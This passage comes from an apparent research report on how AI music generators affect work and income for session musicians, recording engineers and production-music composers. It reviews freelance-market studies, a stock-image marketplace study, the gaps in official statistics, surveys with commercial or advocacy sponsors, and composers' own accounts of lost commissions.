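The study can't show whether AI took work from musicians, because it uses audio jobs to estimate what would have happened without AI. Audio made up less than 1% of the posts but counts for a third of the comparison group, because the calculation gives each type of job equal weight. The category also mixes music and sound design with voice-overs. Using audio for comparison made sense because ChatGPT doesn't record music and the data end before Suno and Udio could produce convincing songs. It would be a mistake with newer data, because any drop in audio posts caused by song generators would lower the comparison group and make ChatGPT's effect on writing look smaller than it was.

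Image generators are a closer parallel to Suno, because they produce a finished creative work from a short description. In the year after they came out in the summer of 2022, job posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% relative to the same manual-intensive jobs.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected occupations. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after the release of image generators. Hui and colleagues left audio editors out of both affected groups.

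The 2% fall is much smaller than the 30% fall in writing posts, and it probably understates the loss. Hui and colleagues transformed the job counts in a way that lets changes be read as percentages when the counts are large, but not when they are usually zero, and most freelancers start no new job in a typical month. They also report that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and that writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these declines imply a drop of roughly 14% in jobs per writer.

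Among these freelancers, those with higher past earnings and better records seem to have lost more than others, although this result is less certain than the estimate of the average loss. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by two of the same economists, suggests that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. The successful freelancers had also kept their prices high.

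Researchers at the University of Oxford (2025) analysed millions of data points from a freelancing site and found that demand fell for some jobs and rose for others. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes sharp losses in translation but benefits in technical work, where AI more often helps workers than replaces them. A mixing engineer who uses AI to clean up a noisy vocal could benefit in the same way, while a demo singer is more likely to lose work.

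### Do clients now care more about price?

Musicians could keep their jobs and still lose income through commodification, in which clients come to treat one person's work as interchangeable with another's and choose mainly on price. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) looks for evidence of this in 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicted a freelancer's number of contracts from four kinds of information: self-description, education and experience, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. To measure how much each kind mattered, they ran the model with all 16 combinations of the four and averaged how much adding that kind changed the prediction. This average is called a Shapley value.

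Siddiq and Zhang then compared occupations by how much of their work a language model could speed up. In translation, the most exposed occupation, the three signals of skill contributed 7.8% less to predicted demand after ChatGPT than in unexposed occupations, and price contributed 1.1% more. In the last four quarters, the figures were 10.1% and 1.8%.

Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that part of the fall in the value of skill follows arithmetically from the fall in demand. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so when contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7%, at least one contribution had to shrink. A profile that describes a translator's skills also reveals that the person is a translator, so if clients wanted fewer translators at every skill level, this could appear in the model as a decline in the value of skill.

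A better test is whether clients switched from expensive freelancers to cheap ones. On Upwork, higher-priced freelancers used to get more contracts than cheaper ones. In the last four quarters, their contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by about 8% relative to those of cheaper freelancers, after subtracting any similar change in unexposed occupations. Contracts for freelancers with strong profiles similarly fell by about 10% relative to contracts for those with weak profiles. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the shift towards cheaper freelancers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

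The recent shift is also uncertain. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among job categories 2,000 times to see how often randomly assigned scores would give similar results. About 12% of the shuffles produced a price shift at least as large as the real one in the last four quarters, and about 17% produced as large a change in the value of a strong profile. Only 0.5% produced both changes in the direction that commodification predicts. Clients have probably become more sensitive to price for work that language models can do, but most of the evidence comes from a single year.

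Musicians are again in the comparison group. Siddiq and Zhang gave "Audio & Music Production" an exposure score of zero because they matched it to sound engineering technicians, whose work a language model can't speed up much. That score doesn't measure exposure to song generators. Graphic designers also scored zero, yet Demirci and colleagues estimate that graphic design job posts fell by about 18% after image generators came out. Lyricists, who were scored together with poets and other creative writers, got 0.67, higher than copywriters' 0.62.

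If the same change happened in session work, a guitarist with many credits would have less of an advantage over a cheaper newcomer. Siddiq and Zhang's data cover about two years in which convincing song generators were available, so someone could test this by treating audio as an affected occupation.

### An image marketplace that admitted AI

Writers and designers on Upwork mostly make things to order. Many production-music composers instead make a track first and hope someone will license it, as photographers do with stock images. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied what happened when a large stock-image site let contributors sell AI images.

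The site announced the change in December 2022 and put it into effect about six months later. It required contributors to label AI images and, because of copyright concerns, barred AI images of real brands such as Starbucks or Tesla. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 395 search terms for brands with more than 1,400 ordinary ones, such as "tennis ball". Their sample contained almost 3.3 million images.

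The table shows how ordinary searches changed relative to branded ones after the site began allowing AI images. The percentages are converted from Goldberg and Lam's logarithmic estimates.

| Monthly measure | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Contributors | +89% | −22% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% |

Buyers purchased many more images in total, but none of the increase went to people working without AI. Their sales fell by more than their output, which suggests that buyers were choosing AI images instead of theirs. The remaining contributors of non-AI images sold roughly 12% less on average.

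Not all AI users did well either. The number of contributors grew much faster than sales, so average sales per contributor fell by about a fifth. Contributors couldn't compete by charging less because the site sets one price for nearly all images. Where composers negotiate their own fees, the same competition could lower those fees as well as their sales.

Buyers benefited from more choice. New images became more varied and less like those already on sale, and a model trained on earlier purchases predicted that they were slightly more likely to sell. The number of new images rose by about 160% for niche subjects and 85% for popular ones. Reimers and Waldfogel similarly found that AI improved the quality of lower-ranked books.

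The contributors who left seem to have been mostly the weaker ones, since the average appeal of new non-AI images rose slightly. But sales of non-AI images became concentrated among fewer contributors, so some of those who left must have had a substantial share of the market. Non-AI contributors fared better in pictures of people, for which the site requires a signed release from the person shown. Goldberg and Lam think this rule may have made it harder for AI images to replace non-AI ones.

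The comparison has weaknesses. Output of non-AI images had already fallen by about 14% between the announcement and the arrival of AI images. Goldberg and Lam believe contributors left because they expected the competition, but they may have left for another reason. The market for branded images was also very different, with 82% of new images selling, compared with 24% elsewhere. If some photographers responded to the new rules by taking more pictures of branded products, the comparison would exaggerate the decline in ordinary images. Goldberg and Lam got broadly similar results with other comparison groups chosen to reduce these problems.

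This is still the closest test of what might happen to a production music library that accepted AI tracks alongside human ones. It's less informative about session musicians, who are like the models that photographers hire. When a photographer starts generating pictures of people, the models lose their fees, but the site still counts one contributor and the models don't appear in the data.

### Why official statistics can't settle the question

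Studies of ordinary employment disagree more than studies of freelancers do. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews research that found sizable job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also reviews a 2025 study by Chandar, which found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the main American household survey. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI was not the main reason for falling employment among early-career workers in Denmark.

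Employers can be slow to respond to generative AI, even in a field like news publishing, where ChatGPT can do some of the work. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found no sudden collapse in job advertisements for writers and editors. Session work probably responds more like freelance writing than like newspaper employment, because a songwriter who wants a demo only has to decide whether to hire a singer for that recording, while a newspaper has to decide whether it still needs an employee who does many different things.

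Official figures for musicians measure session work poorly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual counts of musicians and sound technicians exclude the self-employed. The American household survey includes self-employed people but classifies workers by their main job. A violinist who teaches 25 hours a week and plays two sessions a month is counted as a teacher, and losing both sessions would not change that.

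Britain's Labour Force Survey has the same problem of counting people by their main job, and the British classification of occupations groups sound engineers with photographers and camera operators. Neither country has a separate category for session musicians, so a singer who lost all her studio work but replaced it with wedding performances would not change the number of musicians counted.

Household surveys also reach few musicians. If one in a thousand workers is a musician, a survey of 60,000 workers would include about 60. If a tenth of all musicians left the profession, that number would fall by about six, but it typically varies by about eight from one sample to the next by chance. Combining several years of surveys would reduce this error but make it harder to tell when any change happened.

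Tax records are more complete but have a similar gap. They can show that a musician's self-employment income fell, but not whether the lost money came from sessions, concerts or lessons. Musicians' accounts of lost work can fill some of this gap, but they can't show what would have happened without AI.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers would need records of individual jobs that show what the musician or engineer was hired to do. The American musicians' union should have contracts for its members' recording sessions, and freelancing sites should have posts for audio jobs from before and after song generators arrived. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences to compare changes in work that Suno can do, such as singing a demo or writing a jingle, with changes in concert sound work, which it can't do.

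Concert work alone is a risky comparison because it was still recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and 2022. Researchers would do better with several comparison tasks, and they would have to check that all of them followed the same trend as demos and jingles before 2024.

Suno's download limits could provide a second test, because in September 2026 they made each usable track much more expensive for Pro subscribers. If cheap tracks had been replacing demo singers and jingle players, some of that work should have come back afterwards. Even if little of it came back, cheap tracks might still have replaced a lot of work, because Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio have no download limit.

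An experiment could measure displacement and the scale effect separately. Researchers would recruit songwriters and small video producers who hire musicians but don't use a song generator, give a random half of them a year's subscription and some training, and record everyone whom both groups paid. Suppose the group without the subscription made 100 recordings and hired two people for each, while the other group made 150 and hired one for each:

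| | Bookings |
|---|---|
| Without song generators (100 × 2) | 200 |
| Scale effect (50 extra recordings × 2) | +100 |
| Displacement (150 recordings × 1 fewer person) | −150 |
| With song generators (150 × 1) | 150 |

The musicians would have lost a quarter of their bookings even though their clients made 50% more music.

The experiment would miss changes that affect the whole market, such as lower fees or new clients who had never hired a musician. It would also reveal little about people who had switched to Suno before the researchers found them. The job records would cover more of the market, but they wouldn't show whether a singer who lost demo work had found something else. To find that out, researchers would have to follow individual musicians, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did in Washington in 1931, but they would need to do so for several years and count income from every source.

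## What musicians and engineers report in surveys

Most recent surveys ask musicians whether they use AI or worry about it, but neither answer shows how much work anyone has lost. A producer may use AI only to remove the hum from a vocal, and a violinist may worry about it in a year when she is fully booked. Researchers could learn a lot by asking people who hire musicians whether they have used AI instead. A songwriter who generates a guitar part instead of hiring a guitarist knows she has done so, even if the guitarist never finds out why he got fewer calls.

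Most of the surveys come from organizations with a stake in the results. Music software companies survey their customers, while musicians' associations and collecting societies that want stricter copyright rules survey their members.

### Savings on studios and session players

*Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) contains the most direct evidence from people who hire musicians. Water & Music, a research company with a newsletter about the music business, surveyed 1,525 musicians for the report in November and December 2025. It did the survey for Moises, which sells AI software for musicians and is best known for stem separation, which splits a finished recording into voice, drums and other parts.

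In a Water & Music survey, two-thirds of the respondents, 1,021 people, had used AI for music-related work in the past year. Water & Music asked them, "What music-related outcomes has AI helped you achieve in the past 12 months?" and let them tick any of 16 options. About 200 of them, or 19.7%, ticked "Reduced costs on studio time or session musicians".

These are buyers reporting that they spent less, so the answer doesn't depend on session players guessing why they have less work. But the option combines two kinds of spending. Both a singer who used AI to clean up a home recording instead of renting a studio and a songwriter who stopped hiring drummers would choose it. The answers also don't show how much anyone saved.

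AI users may have spent some of their savings on making more music. About 29% of them said AI had helped them finish more tracks, and if they hired people for those tracks, other musicians gained work. Water & Music doesn't report how many of this 29% had also cut their spending on studios or players.

Another 40% had used AI to generate accompaniment or backing tracks. Some of these tracks may not have replaced paid work, since 44% had used AI for practice, and musicians don't normally hire a band to practise at home. Only 24% had generated full songs from text.

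Water & Music also told respondents to think of AI as an industry-wide trend, whether or not they used it themselves, and asked, "how has it affected your music-related income in the last 12 months?" Of the 983 who earned money from music, 26% said their income had increased, 56% saw no change and fewer than 4% said it had decreased. The rest weren't sure. Water & Music's summary for Moises's website says the upside outweighs the downside "6-to-1".

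That ratio compares numbers of people, so it doesn't show how much money they gained or lost. If 26 musicians each earned an extra $200 and four each lost $5,000, the group would be $14,800 worse off. Session playing was the fourth most common role among the respondents, but Water & Music doesn't report session players' answers separately. They could have done much worse than the average without changing it much.

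### Whom the companies asked

About 80% of Water & Music's respondents came from the email list, apps and social media followers of Moises, an AI music product, and the rest came from Water & Music's own newsletter and social media. People who keep using an AI product presumably find it useful, and a drummer who has lost demo work to AI has less reason to be on Moises's list. Water & Music acknowledges that its sample doesn't represent all musicians.

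A larger sample wouldn't fix this. If the 1,021 AI users were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for the 19.7% would be

1.96 × √(0.197 × 0.803 / 1,021) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

But the formula only covers random sampling error, and Moises's customers may differ from other musicians in ways it doesn't account for. Teosto's *AI in Finnish Music Industry 2025 Survey* (2025) used a better recruitment method. The Finnish collecting society emailed a questionnaire to all its members, although it also spread the link through partner organizations and social media. The survey's 1,108 respondents still chose whether to answer, so its margin of error has the same limitation.

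Other companies' surveys show how much the choice of respondents can matter. LANDR (2025), which sells automated mastering, surveyed its own community between September 30 and October 6, 2025. Tracklib, which sells samples of recordings made by people, recruited producers for *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025) from its social media followers in October 2025. Muse Group's *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?* covers users of the company's own programs, including the audio editor Audacity.

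| Survey | Sponsor's product | Respondents | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | AI mastering | 1,241 | 87% |
| Muse Group | Music software and sheet music | 1,200 | 70% |
| Water & Music for Moises | AI tools for musicians | 1,525 | 67% |
| Tracklib | Samples of human-made music | 1,734 | 32% |

The 87% figure comes from *New Study Reveals 87% of Producers Already Use AI Tools*, by Ari's Take. Differences in the survey questions explain part of the gap. Tracklib asked producers whether they currently used AI in music production, while Water & Music counted anyone who had used it for music-related work in the past year. But the companies whose customers already use AI also found the most users. Tracklib, which has a reason to promote human-made music, found the fewest and announced its results under the title *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025).

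These differences also affect estimates of lost work. If a fifth of AI users everywhere had cut their spending on studios or players, that would be about 6% of all musicians by Tracklib's figure for AI use and 17% by LANDR's. In Water & Music's own sample, the share is 13%.

The companies' summaries can exaggerate resistance to AI as well as enthusiasm for it. Muse Group writes that 82% of its respondents are against AI generating music, but that figure includes everyone except the 18% who chose getting AI's help to generate music or compositions. The largest group, 28%, chose technical tasks and practice support as what they wanted from AI, and they didn't necessarily oppose other uses. Tracklib says in its press release that 6% of producers generate full songs, but its charts show that this is 6% of those who use AI, or about 2% of all respondents.

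### What songwriters and union members fear

Worry is much more common in surveys by collecting societies and musicians' associations than harm is in surveys by software companies. PRS for Music, a British collecting society, surveyed its members in September 2025 (Simpson, *It is clear why creators are concerned*). Of more than 2,630 respondents, 79% were worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music, up five percentage points from August 2023 (Moore, 2026, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music*).

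PRS also found that 76% of members surveyed agreed AI had the potential to harm creators' livelihoods. This figure doesn't measure how many had lost income. PRS published the results while the British government was deciding whether AI companies could train on copyrighted music without permission, and used them to argue for stronger copyright protection. The members' worry is still real, but the policy debate helps to explain why PRS asked about it.

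The Norwegian collecting society TONO reports in *63 Percent of Young Musicians Fear AI* (2026) that 53% of 1,618 member songwriters, composers and lyricists thought AI threatened their music-making business, up from 38% in 2024. The fear was greatest among those aged 15 to 29. This may be because older members earn more royalties from songs that are already popular, while younger members have to find listeners for new ones. But the answers are predictions, and the increase could reflect two years of news about AI as well as personal experience.

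In a survey of 502 members that the South African collecting society SAMRO (2026) published in April, 65% rated AI's threat to livelihoods at four or five on a five-point scale. Yet 51% thought AI could also create opportunities, so at least 16% must have given both answers. Someone can expect AI to reduce royalties and still find it useful for writing a song. About a third of respondents had tried Suno.

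In January 2026 the Independent Society of Musicians (ISM), a British professional body, published *Brave New World?* with organizations representing actors, authors, illustrators and photographers. Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) reports that 73% of the musicians surveyed believed unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living. The word "unregulated" may have led musicians who want regulation to agree even if their own income had not fallen.

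The Stage describes the report as a compilation of surveys that the organizations carried out between 2023 and 2025, so some of its data may be older than the first convincing song generators. Vaz (2026) says in *Brave New World?* that the report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, but that number covers all five professions. According to The Unsigned Guide, the ISM recruited for an AI survey by inviting any musician, composer or industry member to answer it online in two minutes. Open invitations like this tend to attract people with strong opinions.

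*Brave New World?* reports losses in some of the other professions. Nearly a third of illustrators said they had lost commissions or had clients cancel projects because of generative AI, and more than half of authors reported seeing work disappear, according to The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*. The headline figure for musicians, 73%, measures only what they believe. It therefore doesn't establish the claim by the ISM's chief executive, Deborah Annetts, that AI was having "an enormously damaging impact on the jobs of our musicians", though she may be right.

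### A survey without a commercial sponsor

The Oxford Internet Institute has less at stake. *Musicians at Work in the Platform and AI Era* (de Rijk and Prey, 2026) surveyed 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, Nigeria, the Netherlands and South Korea in March 2025. The European Research Council funded the project. The market research company Ipsos helped run the survey, which recruited volunteers through social media advertising and local networks.

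Its figures on AI concern a different kind of work. 89% of respondents answered no to the question "Do you use any programs to automate communication with followers?" This is not evidence that AI has not replaced musicians, because a singer who answers fans personally may still use AI instead of hiring a guitarist.

In the survey, 26% of the musicians had earned nothing from music in the previous year, and another 29% had earned less than €1,000. These musicians have hardly any music income for AI to reduce. A survey that gives each of them the same weight as a full-time session player could show no change for most musicians, even if the full-time players had lost a great deal of income.

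In November 2025 the researchers interviewed 27 of the musicians about generative AI. Many thought it posed little threat to their careers because it lacked authenticity and emotion and couldn't perform live. Others were less confident, including the Korean singer-songwriter CHICKA dee, who said she felt there was "no room for me as an artist".

The optimists' argument applies better to artists than to session musicians. A fan may care that a singer lived through the heartbreak in her song, but few fans know who played the bass. The artist or producer who hires the session player may care more about the budget.

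### Automated mixing and mastering

Recording engineers face AI tools that do narrower jobs than Suno. A mixing assistant analyses separate tracks and suggests or applies settings, while automated mastering prepares the finished mix for release. Neither needs to generate music, so an engineer can lose work even on a song that people wrote and performed.

The most relevant survey is one that Sonarworks commissioned from Sound On Sound and published in early 2026. Sonarworks sells software for correcting the sound of speakers and headphones, as well as an AI singer. Of the 1,194 respondents, 43% were producers and 21% were audio engineers. They reported using these tools:

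| AI tool | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Audio restoration, such as removing noise | 58% |
| Mixing assistants | 38% |
| Mastering services | 34% |
| Composition tools | 21% |

The 34% could have very different effects depending on who uses the services. An engineer who masters a client's song with AI still gets paid and may do less work. If a producer uses the service instead of hiring an engineer, the engineer loses the fee. If the producer had always mastered her own songs, no engineer loses work.

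Inglis writes in *AI & Music Tech In 2026* that a significant number of Sound On Sound's respondents thought basic mixing skills, such as balancing tracks and correcting their tone, were becoming optional. That would be a form of the de-skilling that Williamson and Cloonan describe, and could make it harder for engineers to charge for routine mixes. Respondents thought musicality, critical listening and the ability to get the best out of people would remain essential.

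Most respondents to the Sonarworks survey didn't expect AI to replace them entirely. About 58% thought it would eventually play a mainly supportive role, 21% expected major automation with human oversight and 9% expected full automation. Asked about their concerns, 77% chose the loss of originality and 42% chose job displacement. Sonarworks concludes that producers worry less about being replaced than about music sounding the same. But 42% is still a large share to be concerned about jobs, particularly in a survey for a company that sells AI.

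Inglis is confident that the results are representative because more than 70% of the respondents were professionals with over ten years' experience. The results are a good guide to what established professionals think, but these respondents are past the years when engineers depend most on low-paid jobs. Beginners and people who have quit could answer differently.

In *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech*, the engineer and author Bobby Owsinski objects that the sample contains too few producers of electronic music, and gives their share as under 3%. But Inglis reports that 38% of respondents worked in electronic music. Owsinski seems to have used the chart of the genres that respondents thought most resistant to AI. He also gives the share using mixing assistants as 48%, ten points higher than Sonarworks does. He reports that 29% named cost savings as a benefit of AI and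 wonders what they were saving on. If they were saving on other engineers' fees, that would be evidence of displacement, but they could also have been saving their own time.

Automated mastering is also common among other groups surveyed, but estimates vary. In Tracklib's survey, 54% of AI users, or about 17% of all respondents, had AI do mastering or tone adjustment. In Water & Music's survey, 32% of AI users, or about 22% of the whole sample, had used it for mixing and mastering. SAMRO's figure for mixing and mastering is 11%.

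Tracklib also asked producers which professions AI would affect most in the next two years. About 56% apparently chose studio engineers and 18% chose session musicians. Producers may see automated mastering every time they upload a song, while a generated guitar part still takes some effort to fit into a recording. However, these producers were predicting effects on other people, and those effects aren't necessarily losses.

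### Engineers who say they have lost work

The clearest reports of engineers actually losing work are anecdotal. In August 2024, 5 Mag, a magazine about house music, wrote that several producers who mastered tracks as a sideline had seen the work "dry up". One said a session might take only a few minutes and bring in $20 to $30 per track. Distributors, the companies that deliver independent artists' songs to streaming services, had begun to offer automated mastering for much less. TuneCore charged $5 per track and DistroKid $99 a year.

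An artist who released 12 songs a year would therefore pay a producer $240 to $360 for mastering, compared with $99 at DistroKid or $60 at TuneCore. One producer told 5 Mag, "I can't go lower than AI". With either service, the artist could also order mastering while uploading the song, without finding an engineer.

Another engineer said that some digital-only labels had stopped sending him tracks but were still releasing music. A lack of new songs therefore doesn't explain his lost work, though the labels may have found a cheaper engineer. He was getting more work mastering for vinyl, where mistakes are expensive, but not enough to replace what he had lost.

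The low-paying jobs seem to have disappeared first, as in Geoff Nicholls's account of drum machines. But accounts from a handful of producers in one magazine can't show how much mastering work has disappeared overall, and 5 Mag had no reason to write about people whose business was steady.

In a promotional article from June 2025, Sonarworks made the same price comparison, putting the cost of mastering at $100 to $500 per album and presenting AI as a way to save money and time. The money customers save this way might otherwise have gone to an engineer.

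### Why both sides can be right

The software companies' customers mostly report benefits, while many members of unions and collecting societies expect harm. Both groups could be right, because the money one musician saves by using software can be a fee that another musician would have earned.

Suppose 240 songwriters each hire a guitarist for one $300 session a year, and 40 guitarists share the work equally. The songwriters then switch to generated guitar:

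| Group | People | Change per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriters | 240 | +$300 | +$72,000 |
| Guitarists | 40 | −$1,800 | −$72,000 |

A company that surveyed only the songwriters would find that AI had left them all better off, while a union that surveyed only the guitarists would find that they had all lost money. A survey of all 280 musicians would show that six gained for every one who lost, about the ratio in Moises's summary, even though the gains and losses cancel out. Once the songwriters paid for their AI subscriptions, musicians as a group would be worse off.

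The 26% and 4% figures can't show whether musicians as a whole earned more or less. The 26% in Water & Music's survey didn't necessarily gain at other musicians' expense. Some may have sold more songs because they finished more, or taken on more mixing work because each job took less time.

The two groups also overlap. A producer might save $500 on drummers and lose $800 in mastering fees. In Water & Music's survey, 37% of AI users were worried about job displacement. PRS members can save on session fees this year while correctly predicting that their royalties will fall later. Their worry and Moises's income figures are about different payments at different times.

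The Finnish Musicians' Union and the UK Musicians' Union have surveyed their professional members about how AI is affecting their work. The survey is part of a wider European study of media and entertainment workers that the European Commission helped to fund. The unions promised results in early 2026. Neither appears to have published them by early December.

Union members aren't a random sample of musicians, and those who have lost work have more reason to respond. The answers would be most useful if the unions asked members how many sessions they had played before and after song generators arrived, and how many times they had used AI themselves instead of hiring someone. A guitarist can remember how many sessions he played last year more reliably than he can say why he played fewer.

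## Music for video, advertising and background playlists

Generators should replace musicians most easily in production music, where buyers often want only a certain mood and length. A film-maker who needs 90 seconds of calm piano under an interview, for example, may not care who plays it, and few viewers will notice. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (Bhargava, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites CISAC's forecast that generated tracks would make up 60% of music libraries' content by 2028. But much of this music was already very cheap, so while a generator saves some buyers thousands of dollars, it saves others nothing.

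### How buyers pay for production music

An advertising agency that commissions a track starts with a brief that describes the mood, the length and when the voice-over comes in, and often includes an existing recording as a reference. Several composers may submit demos, sometimes for no pay. The winner revises the track until the client approves it, then delivers versions of different lengths, along with separate stems so that an editor can turn down the drums while someone is talking. The price depends on where the commercial will run, for how long, and whether the client wants exclusive use of the music.

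Library composers finish a track before it has a buyer. Besides single licences and subscriptions, a library may sell a broadcaster a blanket licence for its whole catalogue. When a television programme uses a track, the producer lists the track on a cue sheet, which collecting societies use to pay the composer. Most online videos have no cue sheet, so the composer depends more on what the library pays.

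Subscriptions had made each use of a track very cheap before AI music generators arrived. Epidemic Sound, a Swedish library, owns all the rights to its more than 55,000 tracks. It gives musicians upfront payments, bonuses and half of the royalties, according to its *Epidemic Group publishes 2025 Annual and Sustainability Report* (2026). Videos with its music get over three billion views a day on YouTube and TikTok, and its 2025 revenue was SEK 1,828 million, or about SEK 1.70 (17 US cents) per thousand views. The price for video use alone is lower, because the revenue includes royalties from music streaming.

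Someone who makes YouTube videos may therefore save nothing with a generator, since a track costs 50 cents on Suno's Pro plan and YouTube's own Audio Library is free. The large savings are in commissioned music. Suppose an agency normally pays a composer $5,000 for a commercial, and the composer spends $2,000 of that on session players and a mixing engineer. In the table, Suno's price is real but the other fees are made up, and actual fees vary enormously.

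| | Commissioned track | Generated track that a composer fixes | Generated track alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | $3,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Players and engineer | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Suno Pro, one month | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Total cost to the agency | $5,000 | $1,010 | $10 |

At these prices, it makes no difference to the agency whether a download costs two cents or 50 cents. If the agency hires the composer to fix a generated track, the composer would still be counted as having a job but would earn two-thirds less, and the players and the engineer would lose the job entirely.

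### What video-makers use

Berklee College of Music's *In Sync* (2026) found that 32.7% of 1,003 survey respondents had used AI-generated music as the final audio track in published content. The research company Praxia Insights ran the survey with support from Adobe, which sells video-editing software and AI tools. Praxia didn't tell respondents who the client was.

Music Connection's *Berklee Study Reveals Video Has Become Essential to Music Careers* (2026) reports that 51.9% of the survey's respondents were video creators, 36.5% were musicians and 4.2% were both. Only 1.9%, or about 19 people, worked in music supervision (choosing and licensing music for films, programmes and commercials), so the survey can't show much about film and television. Praxia recruited participants through LinkedIn and Facebook groups and two online panels, and paid them $5 each. About 92% of respondents put their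 own original music in their videos in some form, which suggests that even the video creators were unusually musical.

The 32.7% figure doesn't measure what these people would otherwise have used or paid for. A composer doesn't lose a commission when someone generates a track instead of using a free one. When respondents looked for music for a video, 45.5% saved sounds from social media, 41.4% used YouTube's free library, 34.6% used the library in their editing app and only 19% used generative AI.

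About 328 respondents had published AI music. If 5% of them would otherwise have paid a composer $1,000 each, composers lost about $16,000. If half would have, the loss was $164,000. The survey result is equally consistent with both figures. The survey also counts someone who used AI music once the same as someone who uses it every week.

Among full-time creators, 91.5% used AI-generated music in video in some way, compared with 55.6% of those just starting out. The difference matters for musicians' income because full-time creators probably publish more and have more money to spend on music.

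A survey by Uppbeat found much more resistance. Of 1,792 creators, 20.2% found it acceptable to use AI to generate music, sounds or other creative assets, and 6.7% accepted fully AI-generated content (Uppbeat, 2026). But Uppbeat sells access to music and other material made by people, and *The Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* states that the company surveyed its own community (Beeson, 2026). People who dislike human-made libraries or have already replaced them with Suno have little reason to belong to that community.

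Creators' views on AI are also a poor guide to whether they use it. Among respondents who felt negatively about other people's use of AI, 46% used AI tools in their own work. Some of them may have used AI only to remove noise or write captions, which most respondents accepted. Still, 39% of all respondents said they valued human-made libraries more than before AI became widespread. Some of these creators might keep paying for a library even if they could generate tracks for less, but the survey didn't test that.

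### Composers who have lost work

The clearest reports of lost commissions come from advertising. Cornel Wilczek, who composed the score for the horror film *Talk to Me*, closed his Melbourne studio in 2025 and laid off seven staff after his advertising work had almost disappeared, according to The Queenslander's *Artful Dodger soundtrack composer asked to fix AI music* (2026). Most of his calls that year came from clients who wanted him to make their AI-generated tracks sound "a bit more human". He now works alone on film and television scores and hires freelancers.

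Antony Partos, who co-founded Sonar Music in Sydney, said some advertising companies had played an AI track to a client, got the client's approval and then asked his firm to copy the track. He wouldn't name the clients but said they included fast-food outlets and streaming platforms.

These requests are stronger evidence that AI replaced composers than a drop in work alone, because the clients said they had used a generator. But they don't show that the same clients would otherwise have paid for an original track. Wilczek also blames shrinking advertising budgets, and a client with less money might have licensed a cheap library track instead.

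Copying a generated track may still require players and an engineer, so session musicians can keep their work even when a composer loses the job of writing the music. Advertisers have long asked composers for something close to a reference recording, but the reference used to be a track that a person had written.

Other reports are less conclusive. In Free Malaysia Today's *AI bands signal new era for music business* (2025), the composer Leo Sidran described a sharp slowdown since late 2024 and suspected that AI was a big part of the reason. In CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026), some firms in Singapore said their project budgets had fallen by up to 60%. That figure is the worst case, and the typical loss could be much smaller.

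The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, claims that AI music has reduced its sync income, the fees for using music with moving pictures, by 80%. It sued Suno in May 2026 through its company, Poseidon Wave Media (Complete Music Update's *Suno sued again* (2026)). Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* reports that the suit covers 236 recordings and compositions, and RAIN News' *AI platform sued by music group for using their songs* lists Apple, Sony and the games company Activision among the duo's clients.

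One would expect a generator to replace ambient instrumental music first. But the duo is seeking damages from Suno, which gives it a strong reason to attribute the whole decline to Suno. Buyers could also have moved to a cheaper library or stopped making the kind of programme that used the music. The duo's licensing records could help establish the cause if they show which clients left and what those clients used instead.

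Advertising composers had other problems in the same years. GEMA (2026) reported that its figures for the advertising market fell in 2025, but did not attribute the decline to AI. Simon Lister of the music company Squeak E. Clean told Campaign Brief, an Australian trade magazine, that shorter commercials for social media and smaller budgets for large campaigns had changed the work. In Britain, PCAM (2026), an association of composers and producers who work in advertising and other media, warned members about consolidation among the big advertising groups. It described the wider economy as challenging in a later newsletter (PCAM, 2026).

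The named cases make it very likely that musicians have lost some commissions to generators, but they can't show how much of the decline is due to AI. If smaller budgets explained the whole decline, agencies should have cut spending on music about as much as spending on camera crews or editing. If they cut spending on music much more, generators would be a likelier cause.

### One library's results

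A music library's accounts can show whether customers are leaving, though not always why. Epidemic Sound's revenue grew 29% in 2024 (Epidemic Sound, 2025), then fell 5% in 2025, when it would have grown 3% without exchange-rate changes. On the same basis, growth recovered to 10% in the first half of 2026 and reached 14% in the second quarter.

Epidemic Sound's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the weak year to the strong Swedish krona and a change in how YouTube distributes some royalties, and says that subscription revenue grew. The company has an interest in reassuring investors, but it also lists competition from generative AI as a risk. Some customers may have switched to AI generators in 2025, but a mass departure seems unlikely given the growth in subscription revenue and the recovery in 2026, even though Suno had improved by then.

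The recovery doesn't necessarily mean more work for musicians. In 2025 Epidemic launched AI tools that find music for a video and let customers alter individual instruments in a track. A customer who can remove the guitar from an existing track has less need to commission a new track. Epidemic set up a $1 million bonus pool for the musicians whose tracks customers adapt.

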